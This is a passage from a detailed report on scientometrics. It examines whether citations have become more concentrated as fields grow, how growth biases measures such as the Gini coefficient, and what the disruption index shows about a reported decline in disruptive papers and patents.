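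Real citation counts vary more than the Poisson model predicts. In simulations for *Prediction of citation dynamics of individual papers* (2019), papers expected to receive 10 citations over 25 years received between 3 and 20, and those expected to receive 1,000 received between 700 and 1,200. With pure Poisson variation, nearly all the papers in the second group would have received between about 900 and 1,100. The table therefore probably exaggerates how stable the most-cited papers would be, but in the simulations, too, chance matters proportionally less at high counts.

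Chance could also explain part of the difference in citation decay. A paper near the top of a small field's list has often had a lucky year, so its count is likely to fall the next. If the underlying rates follow Price's 1/n³ pattern, a paper with k citations this year will get about k − 2 next year on average, even if interest in it has not changed. A paper with 10 citations would appear to lose 20 per cent, and one with 1,000 would appear to lose 0.2 per cent. Chu and Evans don't give enough detail about their regressions to show how far this affected their estimates.

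A related difficulty is that the list has fifty papers whatever the size of the field. That is 5 per cent of a year's output in a field that publishes 1,000 papers, but 0.05 per cent in one that publishes 100,000. The small field's list therefore extends much further down the ranking, to papers that may differ by only a citation or two. Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of ranking*, studied 30 rankings of things as different as universities and English words. They found that when many new members enter a ranking, only its top is stable. This suggests that a top-fifty list should look steadier in a large field simply because it covers only the extreme top.

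However, their model of random movements also implies an opposite effect. All else being equal, a list that covers a smaller share of the whole loses members faster, because a random jump is more likely to carry them off it. The net effect of list length is therefore hard to predict. Chu and Evans could have checked it by repeating the rank correlation for a fixed percentage of papers, such as the top 1 per cent, as they did for citation shares and decay.

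A fairer comparison would also remove the difference in citation counts. Researchers could randomly discard citations in a large field until its leading papers had as many as the leading papers in a small field, then compare how steady the two rankings were. If the large field's ranking were still steadier, chance could not fully explain the difference.

It is harder to explain by chance how quickly new papers rise. In a small field, a paper can have a lucky year long after publication, which could lengthen the median time papers take to first reach the top. Citation counts are steadier in a large field, but that alone would not bring papers to the top soon after publication.

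### Methods papers and narrower fields

Chu and Evans's own example of a paper that remained among the most cited while its field advanced, the 1976 protein assay, describes a laboratory method. If many of the most-cited papers do the same, a stable list may mean only that laboratories have kept using the same techniques. *It's all too much* (2021), a Physics Today editorial about the study, considered this explanation and noted that the most-cited paper in all of science describes another protein assay, from 1951. Citations to such papers increase with the number of scientists who use the method.

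The editorial rejected the explanation for physics, because the most-cited articles in the journal *Applied Physics Letters* do not describe methods. One of them contributed to a Nobel Prize for the blue light-emitting diode. But one journal is weak evidence about all of applied physics, and the example does not cover biology, where the objection is strongest. A better test would remove methods papers from every subject and recalculate the rank correlations.

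Chu and Evans suspect that large fields are missing new paradigms, partly because of evidence that research now takes more effort and money to produce similar gains. This is a reasonable concern, but stable citation rankings cannot show that researchers overlooked a better paradigm.

Chu and Evans concede that the subjects they studied may be too broad, but say that studying smaller specialities on a large scale would require better ways of classifying papers. The economist Joshua Graff Zivin similarly told Axios that fields can blend into one another and are hard to define. If a large subject consists of many separate specialities, its most-cited papers may be the few that all of them cite. Those papers could stay the same for decades while each speciality replaced its own leading papers.

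Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact*, studied narrower fields within physics using the subject codes that authors choose for their papers in the American Physical Society's journals. Using 482,566 papers published between 1893 and 2010, they found that the most-cited 1 per cent of papers generally received a larger share of citations in larger subfields. Chu and Evans's result on citation shares is therefore not confined to very broad subjects.

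The comparison did not cover whether the most-cited papers kept that position for longer in the larger subfields. Zeng and colleagues found that a paper's citations in its first five years have become a better predictor of its citations in the next five. They interpret this as stronger preferential attachment, but the correlation would also rise if papers received more citations, because chance would then matter less.

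### Tests with other data

Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024), in *The Gerontocratization of Science*, examined a similar question with 16 collections of papers from OpenAlex covering 1980 to 2019. The collections ranged from about 24,000 papers on grammar to nearly 1.6 million in neuroscience. The researchers compared the fifty most-cited papers in successive years, using a measure that gives more weight to overlap near the top of the list. The lists became more stable over time in all the collections.

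They found a similar trend when they ranked papers by PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves important in the citation network. They also found that the papers that together received 80 per cent of each year's citations became a smaller proportion of the literature, and that in nearly all the collections the average age of these papers rose by almost five years. One would expect the leading papers to get older if newer ones rarely replaced them.

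These results, from a different database and narrower fields, support Chu and Evans's description of the trend. They are weaker evidence that field size causes the trend, because Houssard and colleagues tracked changes over time and did not test whether larger fields had more stable lists than smaller ones in the same year. They also did not correct the lists for high citation counts being steadier than low ones.

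To isolate the effect of growth, Houssard and colleagues built a simulation in which each new paper makes ten references. Each reference has an 80 per cent chance of going to a paper that already has citations, chosen with probability proportional to its citation count. Otherwise it goes to a randomly chosen uncited paper from the previous two years. They varied the growth rate and ran each version until it contained 50,000 papers. Faster growth made the yearly lists of leading papers more stable and citations more unequal.

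Houssard and colleagues rank papers by the citations they receive in a single year. The preferential attachment models in which faster growth brings slightly more changes of leader per year rank papers by total citations, so the two results may not conflict. In Houssard and colleagues' simulation, a faster-growing literature of a given total size has more new papers each year, so each yearly ranking is based on more citations. Some of the additional stability may therefore arise because chance affects the rankings less.

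The simulation also doesn't model overloaded readers, since new work always gets the same 20 per cent chance, however many papers appear. *The gerontocracy of science* (2026), the journal version of the study, concludes that exponential growth alone can generate the pattern. If so, a stable canon in a growing field is not by itself evidence that researchers have changed how they read. Houssard and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't show how much growth matters compared with other causes, such as search engines and differences in paper quality.

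### Chu and Evans's proposals

Chu and Evans suggest that the most prestigious journals reserve space for papers less tied to the canon, and that universities reward fewer, deeper and more original contributions. They also recommend changes to graduate training and a widely accepted measure of novelty for judging papers and grant applications. They do not propose limiting the number of papers, because they consider a limit impractical and think it could backfire by encouraging scientists to publish safe work. Chu (2022), in the lecture slides *Too many papers?*, adds that scientists who want to change a large field may need to work outside it, or even outside academia.

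Space in prestigious journals could help unfamiliar work find readers whether or not field size is why it now struggles. The benefits of publishing less depend much more on how large the effect of field size is. By the supplement's estimate, halving a field's yearly output would lower the rank correlation of its leading papers by less than 0.03.

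## Whether citations have become more concentrated over time

Chu and Evans compared fields of different sizes. An older dispute is about whether citations have become concentrated on a smaller share of papers as science as a whole has grown. Careful studies, often using the same database, have variously found that concentration rose, fell or hardly changed. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies treat uncited papers.

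### Online journals

The dispute began when journals put their back issues online. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), the sociologist James Evans, later Chu's co-author, reported that online access narrowed the range of work that researchers cite. Many people had expected easier access to widen it. Evans combined 34 million articles and their citations from 1945 to 2005 with records of which journal issues were online between 1998 and 2005.

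According to Open Access News (2008), Evans calculated the average age of each article's references and the average number of back issues online for the journals it cited. For each additional year of back issues a journal had online, references to that journal were about a month younger on average. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *online journal paradox* (2008), each additional year was also associated with 14 per cent fewer distinct articles cited. Evans argued that hyperlinks lead researchers quickly to the prevailing opinion, which may speed up consensus but narrow the range of ideas they build on.

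In *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) replied that citations had become more widely spread. They followed about 27 million papers in Web of Science and counted the citations each received within two and five years. At the start of the twentieth century, 10 to 20 per cent of papers received a citation within two years. By 2005 the figure was 80 per cent in medicine, 60 per cent in the natural sciences and engineering, and 55 per cent in the social sciences. The humanities were an exception, perhaps because scholars there often cite books.

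Larivière and his co-authors also calculated what share of papers accounted for 80 per cent of citations. Between 1990 and 2005, that share rose from 24 to 33 per cent in medicine and from 19 to 28 per cent in the social sciences, which means citations became less concentrated. But in medicine and the natural sciences, citations had become more concentrated between the 1960s and about 1990, so the answer depends partly on the starting year.

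Their third measure, which Evans had also used, was the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of each paper's share of citations. The five-paper field from the first section, with 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 citations, has an index of 0.325. Combining two such fields halves the index to about 0.163 but leaves the Gini coefficient at 0.4. The index therefore falls as a literature grows, even if citations remain just as unequal. Larivière and colleagues acknowledged that its long decline reflected only the growing number of papers.

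Larivière and colleagues did not measure online availability either, so they could not directly test Evans's claim. Putting a journal online might have narrowed what people cited from it, while longer reference lists spread citations over more papers overall. They thought it more likely that Evans had found a marginal effect or an artefact.

### How growth changes the measures

Kim and colleagues argued that neither side's measures could be trusted while the totals were changing. They demonstrated the problem, marginals bias, with a simulation:

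1. For each field and year, create as many imaginary papers as the field really published.
2. Give later papers as many citations to hand out as they really made.
3. Sort the imaginary papers into four tiers: the top 1 per cent, the next 9 per cent, the next 20 per cent and the remaining 70 per cent. Make a paper in each tier four times as likely to receive a citation as one in the tier below, so that a top paper is 64 times as likely as a bottom one.
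4. Hand out the citations at random with these odds, then calculate the Gini coefficient.

The odds never changed in the simulation, so a reliable measure would have stayed flat, but the Gini coefficient fell as the totals grew. The simulated figures closely followed the real ones. The share of papers with at least one citation was even more misleading. Kim and colleagues also cite *Modeling a Century of Citation Distributions* (2008) for the finding that most of the decline in uncited papers since 1900 came from growth in later publications and their citations.

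The bias arises because, when citations are scarce, a few papers in the bottom tier get one and the rest get none, although all had the same chance of being cited. When there are more citations, chance creates smaller proportional differences between these papers.

To correct for this, Kim and colleagues randomly drew as many papers from each later year as the field had published in 1996, then as many citations to those papers as the 1996 papers had received. They repeated the draw several times, calculated the coefficient for each sample and averaged the results. On the simulated data, the correction removed the false decline.

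On the real data, it left no change in the humanities and only a slight decline in the social sciences and in mathematics and computer science. Health showed a decline that seemed genuine but stopped around 2005. When Kim and colleagues gave each field except the humanities the same totals of 30,000 papers and 30,000 citations a year, most of the differences between fields disappeared too.

However, the coefficient can hide opposite movements within a field. In health, the proportion of papers with at least one citation trended weakly upward, but the corrected Herfindahl-Hirschman index also rose after 2007, as the most-cited papers gained a larger share of citations. Kim and colleagues also saw hints of rising concentration at the top in mathematics and computer science from about 2008.

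The correction estimates what inequality would have looked like without growth in the totals, but it does not rule out that growth changed researchers' habits. Kim and colleagues suggest that pressure to publish may have produced more papers that few people cite, while better search tools helped researchers find a wider range of work. If these effects offset each other, inequality could have stayed level even though both were strong.

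### Counting uncited papers or leaving them out

Growth pushes the Gini coefficient down when uncited papers are included, as they were in Kim and colleagues' analysis, and up when they are left out. The table shows this with a calculation made for this report. It uses Kim and colleagues' four tiers and assumes Poisson variation around each paper's expected citation count. The average rises from one citation per paper to four, but the odds stay the same.

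| Measure | Average of 1 citation | Average of 4 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with no citations | 60% | 23% |
| Gini coefficient, all papers | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gini coefficient, papers cited at least once | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gini coefficient, papers cited at least twice | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Citations going to the top 1% of all papers | 18% | 18% |
| Citations going to the top 1% of cited papers | 9% | 14% |

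The same citing habits produce a falling coefficient for all papers and a rising one for cited papers. If u is the proportion of uncited papers, the two coefficients are related by

G(all) = u + (1 − u) × G(cited)

When citations are scarce, most cited papers have only one or two, so they look fairly equal. As citations become more plentiful, the leading papers gain many more than the rest, while previously uncited papers enter the cited group with a single citation. Both changes raise G(cited), but u falls so much that G(all) still falls.

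Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found a similar reversal in real data. They analysed journals that Web of Science covered continuously from 1980 to 2020. They counted the citations that papers published in a given year later received, and separately counted how many of the references made in a given year went to each earlier paper.

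| Method | Change in Gini, uncited papers included | Change in Gini, uncited papers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Citations later received | 5–8% fall | 0–2.5% fall for almost all time windows |
| References made in a year | 5–8% fall | 4–7% rise |

Studies that count references leave out uncited papers unless researchers add them, which helps explain why such studies have tended to find rising concentration. Kozlowski and colleagues prefer to include every paper and conclude that citations are increasingly scattered. They adjusted for differences between fields and for citation inflation, the growth in references and citations over time. But dividing every count in a year by the same number leaves uncited papers at zero, so the adjustment for inflation does not remove marginals bias.

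The fall in the top right of the table is better evidence that citations have spread out, because growth alone should have pushed that figure up. However, the fall is at most 2.5 per cent. Kozlowski and colleagues also found that the top 1 per cent of papers kept a stable share of about 10 per cent of citations. The top 10 per cent's share of citations within two years of publication fell from 50 to 44 per cent, so the losses were among well-cited papers below the top 1 per cent.

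The interpretation of Chu and Evans's results also depends on whether they counted uncited papers. If they counted only cited papers, as seems likely from their figures, growth would push the Gini coefficient and the top papers' shares up, in the direction they reported. If they included uncited papers, growth would push the coefficient down, and any rise they found would be an underestimate. Applying Kim and colleagues' resampling to each subject at different sizes could show how much of the increase remains after accounting for growth.

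### Concentration among well-cited papers

Varga (2022), in *The narrowing of literature use and the restricted mobility of papers*, looked for both trends at once. For each year from 1970 to 2019, he took the references that papers in the Science Citation Index made to work up to thirty years old. To focus on papers with some influence, he left out cited papers that received fewer than two citations that year. Among the rest, the Gini coefficient rose throughout the period except in the 1990s. It fell back to its mid-1980s level in the middle of that decade and returned to its earlier trend by the mid-2000s.

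The interruption occurred mainly in biology, particularly biochemistry and genetics. Varga suggests it was linked to the Human Genome Project, which led to cheaper sequencing equipment and may have widened the range of biomedical research. In the same decade, the proportion of papers with at least a few citations began to rise steeply, after declining slightly since 1970. When Varga included uncited papers in the calculation, the coefficient fell sharply from the mid-1990s. So a wider range of work was being cited even as the leading papers gained a larger share of citations.

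Some of the rise may be an artefact of longer reference lists. The average paper's list grew by 2.9 per cent a year, or about fourfold over the period. In the calculation above, a fourfold rise in citations lifts the Gini coefficient for papers cited at least twice from 0.37 to 0.54 with no change in citing habits. Varga also estimated how quickly the number of papers falls as citation counts rise, using only papers with ten or more citations. This measure shows the same trend and is probably less affected by longer reference lists, since multiplying every count in a perfect power law by the same number does not change its slope. But real data fit a power law only approximately, and the fixed threshold of ten included lower-ranked papers as citations became more common.

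Varga then tested whether early success had become a better guide to later success. Citations to papers published in a given year typically peak two years later. He compared papers' ranks before that peak with their ranks at the peak, and their ranks at the peak with their ranks in later years. Both comparisons showed increasingly stable rankings, and the top 1 per cent of papers overlapped more.

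Varga explains this with a network model in which 104,000 new papers cite 100,000 existing ones by preferential attachment, averaging about 3.6 references per new paper. He varied how unequal the existing papers' citation counts were at the start but kept the number of new references the same. The more unequal the initial counts were, the better they predicted the new ones.

The reason is that chance rarely closes a large gap. In Varga's model, the proportion of the variation in new citations that the old counts explain is

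R² = V ÷ (V + m)

Here m is the average number of new citations per paper, and V is the variance of the papers' expected new citations. With m = 4 and V = 12, R² is 0.75. If rising inequality raises V to 36, R² rises to 0.90.

More citations can raise R² without more inequality, just as they can raise Chu and Evans's rank correlations. If every paper's expected count doubles, m rises to 8, V quadruples to 48, and R² rises from 0.75 to 0.86. Varga's simulations show that inequality can stabilize rankings, but longer reference lists may account for part of the stability in his data.

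Varga says the findings are open to interpretation. More predictable rankings mean that scientists recognize important results sooner if early citations identify the best papers, but that good papers which start slowly have less chance to recover if early citations owe more to fame or luck. Deciding between these interpretations would require judging the papers' quality without relying on citations.

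### Inequality among authors

The trend has been clearer among authors. *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) studied about 4 million authors and 26 million papers in the natural, medical and agricultural sciences. Between 2000 and 2015, the most-cited 1 per cent of authors increased their share of citations from 14 to 21 per cent, and the Gini coefficient among authors rose from 0.65 to 0.70. Concentration increased greatly in clinical medicine but hardly at all in chemistry.

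Andersen also co-wrote the 2023 study that found citations becoming more evenly spread across papers. The two results are compatible because an author's citation total depends on how many papers they wrote. Suppose ten people write one paper each, and each paper receives ten citations. Citations are then spread evenly across both authors and papers. If one laboratory head is a co-author on five of the papers, that person has 50 citations while the others still have ten, even though each paper still has ten.

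Larger teams make such cases more common, and Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) notes that collaboration increased over the same period. Nielsen and Andersen therefore also calculated shares after dividing each paper's citations among its authors. They also drew samples with the same number of authors as in 2000, although Kim and colleagues' correction would have held the number of citations constant as well. A growing elite of authors could strengthen the influence of famous names, but it does not show that the same papers remain the most cited.

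### Newer data

More recent studies of parts of the literature do not show a steady increase in concentration. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) reports that the top 1 per cent of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, have received a stable share of citations since 2017. The share was around 10 per cent each year among preprints without curation and around 5 per cent among curated ones. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) gives Gini coefficients mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 for citations at leading AI conferences. At most of them, citations were most evenly spread around 2019 to 2021, while the conferences were expanding, and then became more concentrated again.

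Recent studies still have the old measurement problems. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) finds more unequal citations among preprints than among journal articles, and assumes that sample size does not affect the Gini coefficient. That assumption holds for the two combined five-paper fields above, because their average number of citations per paper stays the same. But authors tend to cite the journal version once it appears, so preprints may average fewer citations, and a lower average alone raises the coefficient if uncited papers are included. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) calculates yearly coefficients for computer science from cited papers only, so growth in citations per paper would raise them.

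Free databases such as OpenAlex make these measurements easier to repeat, but many of their entries are incomplete. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, found that 173.5 million records, 64 per cent of the total, list no references, either because the work has none or because the database did not record them. The review also cites a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications, in which OpenAlex had 586 million references and Web of Science had 725 million.

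*Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* (2026) found that open metadata is missing more references for articles from less prestigious institutions, lower-impact journals and poorer countries. If those articles more often cite work that other researchers overlook, the missing references will make citations look more concentrated than they are. Adding them would then make concentration appear to fall even if nobody cited differently.

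## The disruption index and the reported decline in papers and patents

A citation count measures how often later researchers cite a paper, but not whether they still use the earlier work it built on. Of two papers with a hundred citations each, one may lead readers back to its sources, while the other may make its sources unnecessary. Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, proposed an index to distinguish these cases and first applied it to patents. They called it the CD index, for consolidation and destabilization, but most people now call it the disruption index.

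### How the index works

To score a paper or patent, one finds every later work that cites it or any of its references, and sorts these works into three groups:

- *paper only*: works that cite the paper but none of its references
- *both*: works that cite the paper and at least one of its references
- *references only*: works that cite at least one of its references but not the paper

The score is then

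CD = (paper only − both) ÷ (paper only + both + references only)

Suppose 30 later works cite a paper but none of its references, 50 cite both the paper and its references, and 20 cite only its references. The paper's score is (30 − 50) ÷ 100, or −0.2, so it has mostly consolidated the work it drew on. The score would be 1 if all 100 works cited only the paper, and −1 if they all cited both.

A score close to zero is harder to interpret because it can mean either that "paper only" and "both" are about equal or that most later works cite the paper's references but not the paper itself. If 920 works in the example had cited only the references, instead of 20, the score would have been −0.02. The "references only" group can move a score closer to zero but cannot change its sign.

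A work with no recorded references scores 1 once another work cites it, because there are no recorded references for later works to cite. The patents on the scanning tunnelling microscope and on PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, both score 1.00 for this reason. Such records are central to the later dispute over the decline.

Scores also change as citations accumulate, so researchers usually count only those from the first five years after publication. The patent on PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, scored 0.16 after five years and 0.37 by 2010. At first, most later patents cited its predecessors but not PageRank itself. A patent by Richard Axel and colleagues on inserting foreign genes into cells rose from 0.70 to 0.95. By 2010, nearly 340 patents had cited it, only one of which also cited its predecessors, and 14 others had cited only the predecessors.

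The index is almost uncorrelated with how often a work is cited. Among 2.9 million American patents granted between 1977 and 2005, Funk and Owen-Smith found a correlation of only 0.03. They therefore offered a second version, which multiplies the score by the citation count, to measure the size of a work's effect as well as its direction. Most of the later research on the decline uses the first version, in which a rarely cited work can have the same score as a heavily cited one.

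### Whether the scores match expert judgement

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, give six well-known examples, all scored after five years.

| Work | Score |
|---|---|
| Axel and colleagues' patent on inserting genes into cells | 0.70 |
| Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA (1953) | 0.62 |
| PageRank patent | 0.16 |
| Kohn and Sham's paper on calculating the structure of electrons (1965) | −0.22 |
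| Baltimore's paper on viruses that carry RNA (1970) | −0.55 |
| Monsanto's patent on a herbicide-resistant soybean | −0.85 |

Watson and Crick's double helix replaced earlier models of DNA, such as Linus Pauling's triple helix, so later authors had little reason to cite the older work. Kohn and Sham turned an existing theorem into a practical method, and people who used the method often cited the theorem too. Both papers contributed to Nobel Prizes and received more than a hundred citations within five years. A negative score therefore doesn't mean a paper was unimportant.

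Baltimore's paper scores as strongly consolidating, even though its finding surprised many biologists. It reported an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and they had assumed that genetic information flowed only the other way. The paper presumably scores this way because the discovery overturned that belief without making earlier research on the viruses that carry the enzyme obsolete, so people went on citing it.

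Funk and Owen-Smith's own checks gave the index only weak support. Patents from universities and from federally funded research scored slightly higher than others, as expected if such research is more fundamental, but the correlations were only about 0.02. Some individual scores were also odd. Funk and Owen-Smith gave Mobil's improved process for extracting gas from tar sands as an example of a consolidating invention, but its score was 0.17 after five years, when only one later patent had cited it. An early Kodak patent on digital cameras scored just 0.06, which they attributed to the lack of a single patent covering digital photography.

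*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) provides stronger evidence from a survey in which researchers in various fields nominated papers that had either broken with earlier theory, methods or findings, or extended them. The papers they called disruptive averaged 0.21, which is in the top 1 per cent of all scores. Those they called consolidating averaged −0.011, in the bottom 13 per cent. In a random pair with one paper of each kind, the disruptive paper scored higher about 83 per cent of the time. But people tend to nominate clear cases, and a measure that separates these may do much worse on the ordinary papers that determine a field's average.

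*Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness with milestone assignments* (Bornmann and Tekles, 2020) compared versions of the disruption index with a list of milestone papers chosen by the editors of *Physical Review Letters*. The original index matched the list less well than a variant that counts a later paper as citing both the original paper and its references only if it cites at least five of those references. *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?* (Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) compared several versions with experts' assessments of 120,179 biomedical papers, including whether each reported something new.

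However, the literature review *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) points out that a new finding need not be disruptive. Experts may also be biased against very novel work, or may choose papers as milestones partly because they know those papers are highly cited. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues (2026), in *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, give the example of the first planet found around a Sun-like star, in 1995. The discovery transformed astrophysics by adding a new kind of object to study, without necessarily making earlier work obsolete.

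The index measures whether a work displaces its references, which is only one way research can be original. Funk himself told Axios, in *What's slowing down disruptive science*, "If I had my way, I wouldn't call it disruption."

### Team size

The index became widely known through *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), which analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 and found that disruption scores fell as teams grew. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that large teams tended to build on recent, popular ideas and small teams on older, less common ones. The sociologist John Walsh pointed out to The Conversation that the pattern appears even among teams of one to ten people, so it does not depend on very large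 collaborations.

Teams have grown in nearly every field. If larger teams produce less disruptive work, average disruption could fall even if the number of papers stayed the same. But that premise is contested. In Funk and Owen-Smith's patent data, each additional inventor was associated with a slightly higher disruption score, and *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) argues that the advantage of small teams in scientific papers is largely an artefact of measurement.

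### The reported decline

Park and colleagues used the index to test whether science and technology had become less disruptive. Their main sample contained almost 25 million Web of Science papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. They repeated the analysis on about 20 million papers from four other databases, for a total of 45 million papers. In the main analysis, they scored each paper and patent using citations from its first five years.

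The average score fell in every broad field. The table gives the largest and smallest falls for papers and for patents.

| Group | Period | Average at start | Average at end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, physical sciences | 1945–2010 | 0.36 | 0 | 100% |
| Papers, social sciences | 1945–2010 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Patents, drugs and medical | 1980–2010 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 91.5% |
| Patents, computers and communications | 1980–2010 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 78.7% |

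The caption to the graph of these trends gives larger falls for patents, 96.4 and 93.5 per cent. The preprint, *Dynamics of Disruption in Science and Technology* (2021), gives the same figures, but the averages in the table fit the smaller falls.

A fall of 100 per cent in physics means that the average score reached zero, with positive scores balancing negative ones, so some physics papers were still disruptive. The averages fell fastest in the early years. For patents, they began to level off between 2000 and 2005. For papers, the decline since about 1980 was modest in the life and physical sciences but stronger in the social sciences and technology.

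Park and colleagues argue that this similarity across fields is evidence against the idea that researchers have already made the easy discoveries, because fields of different ages would be unlikely to run out of them together. This is plausible, but a change in how all researchers cite earlier work would also affect every field at about the same time.

### Park and colleagues' checks

Park and colleagues tested several other explanations. If an increase in poor papers caused the decline, it should be weaker among the best papers. They found the same decline in *Nature*, *Science* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and in papers that led to Nobel Prizes. It also appeared in all four other databases they checked, and with two alternative versions of the index, which they calculated for random samples of 100,000 papers and 100,000 patents. Counting citations over ten years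 instead of five made the decline somewhat steeper.

Changes in citation habits were a more serious concern. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely a later author is to cite one of its references by chance. As more papers are published, more of them also cite a paper's references but not the paper itself, which pulls its score towards zero. Park and colleagues tried to allow for these changes in three ways.

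They first reduced the "references only" count by the number of references in the paper being scored, or by the average number in its field and year. The decline remained, but this adjustment is mild. Suppose a paper has 30 references, and 20 later works cite only the paper, 10 cite both the paper and its references, and 300 cite only its references. Its score is 0.030, and subtracting 30 from the 300 raises it only to 0.033.

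"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" also reports regressions that compare years while adjusting for the length of reference lists, the average number of authors and the number of new papers in each field and year. Disruption scores still declined. If growth in the number of new papers had caused the whole decline, an adequate adjustment for that number should have removed it.

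Their last test used simulated citation networks:

1. Take two citations made in the same year to papers of the same age, and swap the papers they point to.
2. Repeat this until the network is thoroughly shuffled. Every paper still makes and receives as many citations as before, and the ages of the cited papers are unchanged.
3. Calculate the disruption scores again and compare them with the real ones.

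Park and colleagues compared real papers and patents with those in ten shuffled citation networks. The real ones were less disruptive on average, and the gap grew over time, which suggests that the growth in citations does not fully explain the decline. But they measured the gap in standard deviations, so it could have widened only because larger numbers of citations made the shuffled scores vary less.

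Park and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores was associated with fields, years and individual authors. For papers, stable differences between authors accounted for about 20 per cent, and fields and years for only about 2 per cent each. Scores therefore vary far more within a year than the steep decline in the averages suggests. The 20 per cent associated with authors may include some of the decline, because researchers who began their careers later also published later. Park and colleagues suggest that the burden of knowledge led these newer researchers to rely on narrower parts of the literature.

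### A falling average and a steady number of breakthroughs

Although the average disruption score fell, the number of highly disruptive works hardly changed. Park and colleagues sorted papers and patents with positive scores into four bands, and the yearly counts in the three bands above 0.25 stayed roughly constant while total output grew greatly. The fields that produced these works changed considerably over the decades, so the steady total did not come from the same few fields throughout.

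A field's average disruption score can fall even if the field produces as many highly disruptive papers as before. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers in one year, of which 100 score 0.5 and the rest score zero. The average is 0.05. Some decades later, the field publishes 10,000 papers in a year, and again 100 score 0.5 and the rest score zero. The average is now 0.005, a fall of 90 per cent.

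Whether this is bad news depends on what people expected from the additional papers. Dashun Wang, a co-author of the study on team size, told Axios that scientists are asking new questions at a steady rate and solving problems much faster. The economist Pierre Azoulay took some comfort from the steady number but called the fall in proportion "pretty drastic". If each paper costs about the same to produce, each highly disruptive paper in the example costs ten times as much as it used to, which would be a decline in productivity even though the field is not running out of new ideas.

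Park and colleagues offer two explanations for the constant number of highly disruptive works. Science may have a fixed capacity for such work, which would make it hard to increase through policy. Or the number may depend on which fields are ripe for a breakthrough and what funders support, as the turnover among fields suggests. Both explanations depend on a score of 0.25 meaning the same in 1950 and 2010. If changes in citation habits lowered scores over time, highly disruptive work could have become more common even though the count stayed constant.

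### Narrower use of earlier work

Park and colleagues' explanation for the decline is that scientists and inventors draw on a smaller part of what is already known. They report three trends in support:

- Citations became less diverse, and a growing share went to the most-cited 1 per cent of papers and patents, which themselves became more alike in subject.
- Authors cited their own earlier work more often.
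- The average age of cited work increased.

These trends resemble the pattern Chu and Evans describe, in which overloaded readers fall back on familiar papers. The rising share of the top 1 per cent may partly reflect marginals bias.

In regressions, disruption scores were higher in fields and years with more diverse citations, and lower for papers and patents with more self-citation. An increase in diversity of one standard deviation was associated with a predicted score 303.5 per cent higher for papers, but only 1.3 per cent higher for patents. The figure for papers is so large mostly because the starting score is close to zero, so even a small increase is a large percentage.

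Park and colleagues say in their main text that relying on older work is associated with less disruption. But their methods section reports that, among papers whose references are equally spread out in age, those citing older work scored higher on disruption. By that result, the rising age of references should have made science more disruptive, so it cannot help explain the decline.

The regressions also cannot show that narrow reading causes less disruptive research. Citation diversity is measured for a whole field in a given year, so the comparison does not follow individual researchers who began to read more widely. Papers in a settled field may cite a narrow range of work and score low on disruption because researchers have found a productive approach. Park and colleagues nonetheless recommend giving researchers time to read, including year-long sabbaticals, and rewarding quality over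 quantity.

Park and colleagues also found that a larger total stock of earlier work in a field went with lower disruption scores for patents but higher scores for papers, which complicates the link with growth. They conclude that how much knowledge exists matters less than how much of it researchers use. This result does not directly contradict Chu and Evans, because total stock is different from yearly output.

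### Disruption in large and small fields

Chu and Evans compared disruption with field size itself, using the scores that Wu and colleagues had calculated. For fields of different sizes, they estimated the share of papers with scores above zero and the share with scores in the top 5 per cent overall. Multiplying these shares by field size gives the numbers of papers in the table.

| Papers published in the year | Scores above zero | Number of papers | Top 5% of scores | Number of papers |
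|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A paper in the largest fields is therefore much less likely to be disruptive, as Chu and Evans predicted. But larger fields produce more disruptive papers in total. A field a hundred times larger than another has nearly seven times as many papers in the top 5 per cent. Chu and Evans call these papers highly disruptive, though the cut-off is a score of only 0.0256, about a tenth of the 0.25 above which Park and colleagues found that the number of papers stayed constant. A paper would reach the cut-off if, among 1,000 later works, 26 more cited it without its references than cited it with them.

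These figures also combine the effects of field size and time. Chu and Evans used regression to separate the two for the stability of the most-cited papers, but their supplement contains no such regression for disruption. Part of the difference between small and large fields may therefore come from the general fall in disruption scores over the decades.

The fall in the top 5 per cent could partly reflect how the index is calculated. In a large field, many new papers cite any given reference, so the "references only" count is usually large and scores are closer to zero. That count does not affect whether a score is positive or negative, so it cannot explain why the share of scores above zero fell from 49 to 13 per cent. For that share to fall, a larger proportion of the papers that cite a work must also cite its references. They might do so because they depend more on established research,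 as Chu and Evans believe, or because longer reference lists make such overlaps more likely.

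## The dispute over whether the decline in disruption is real

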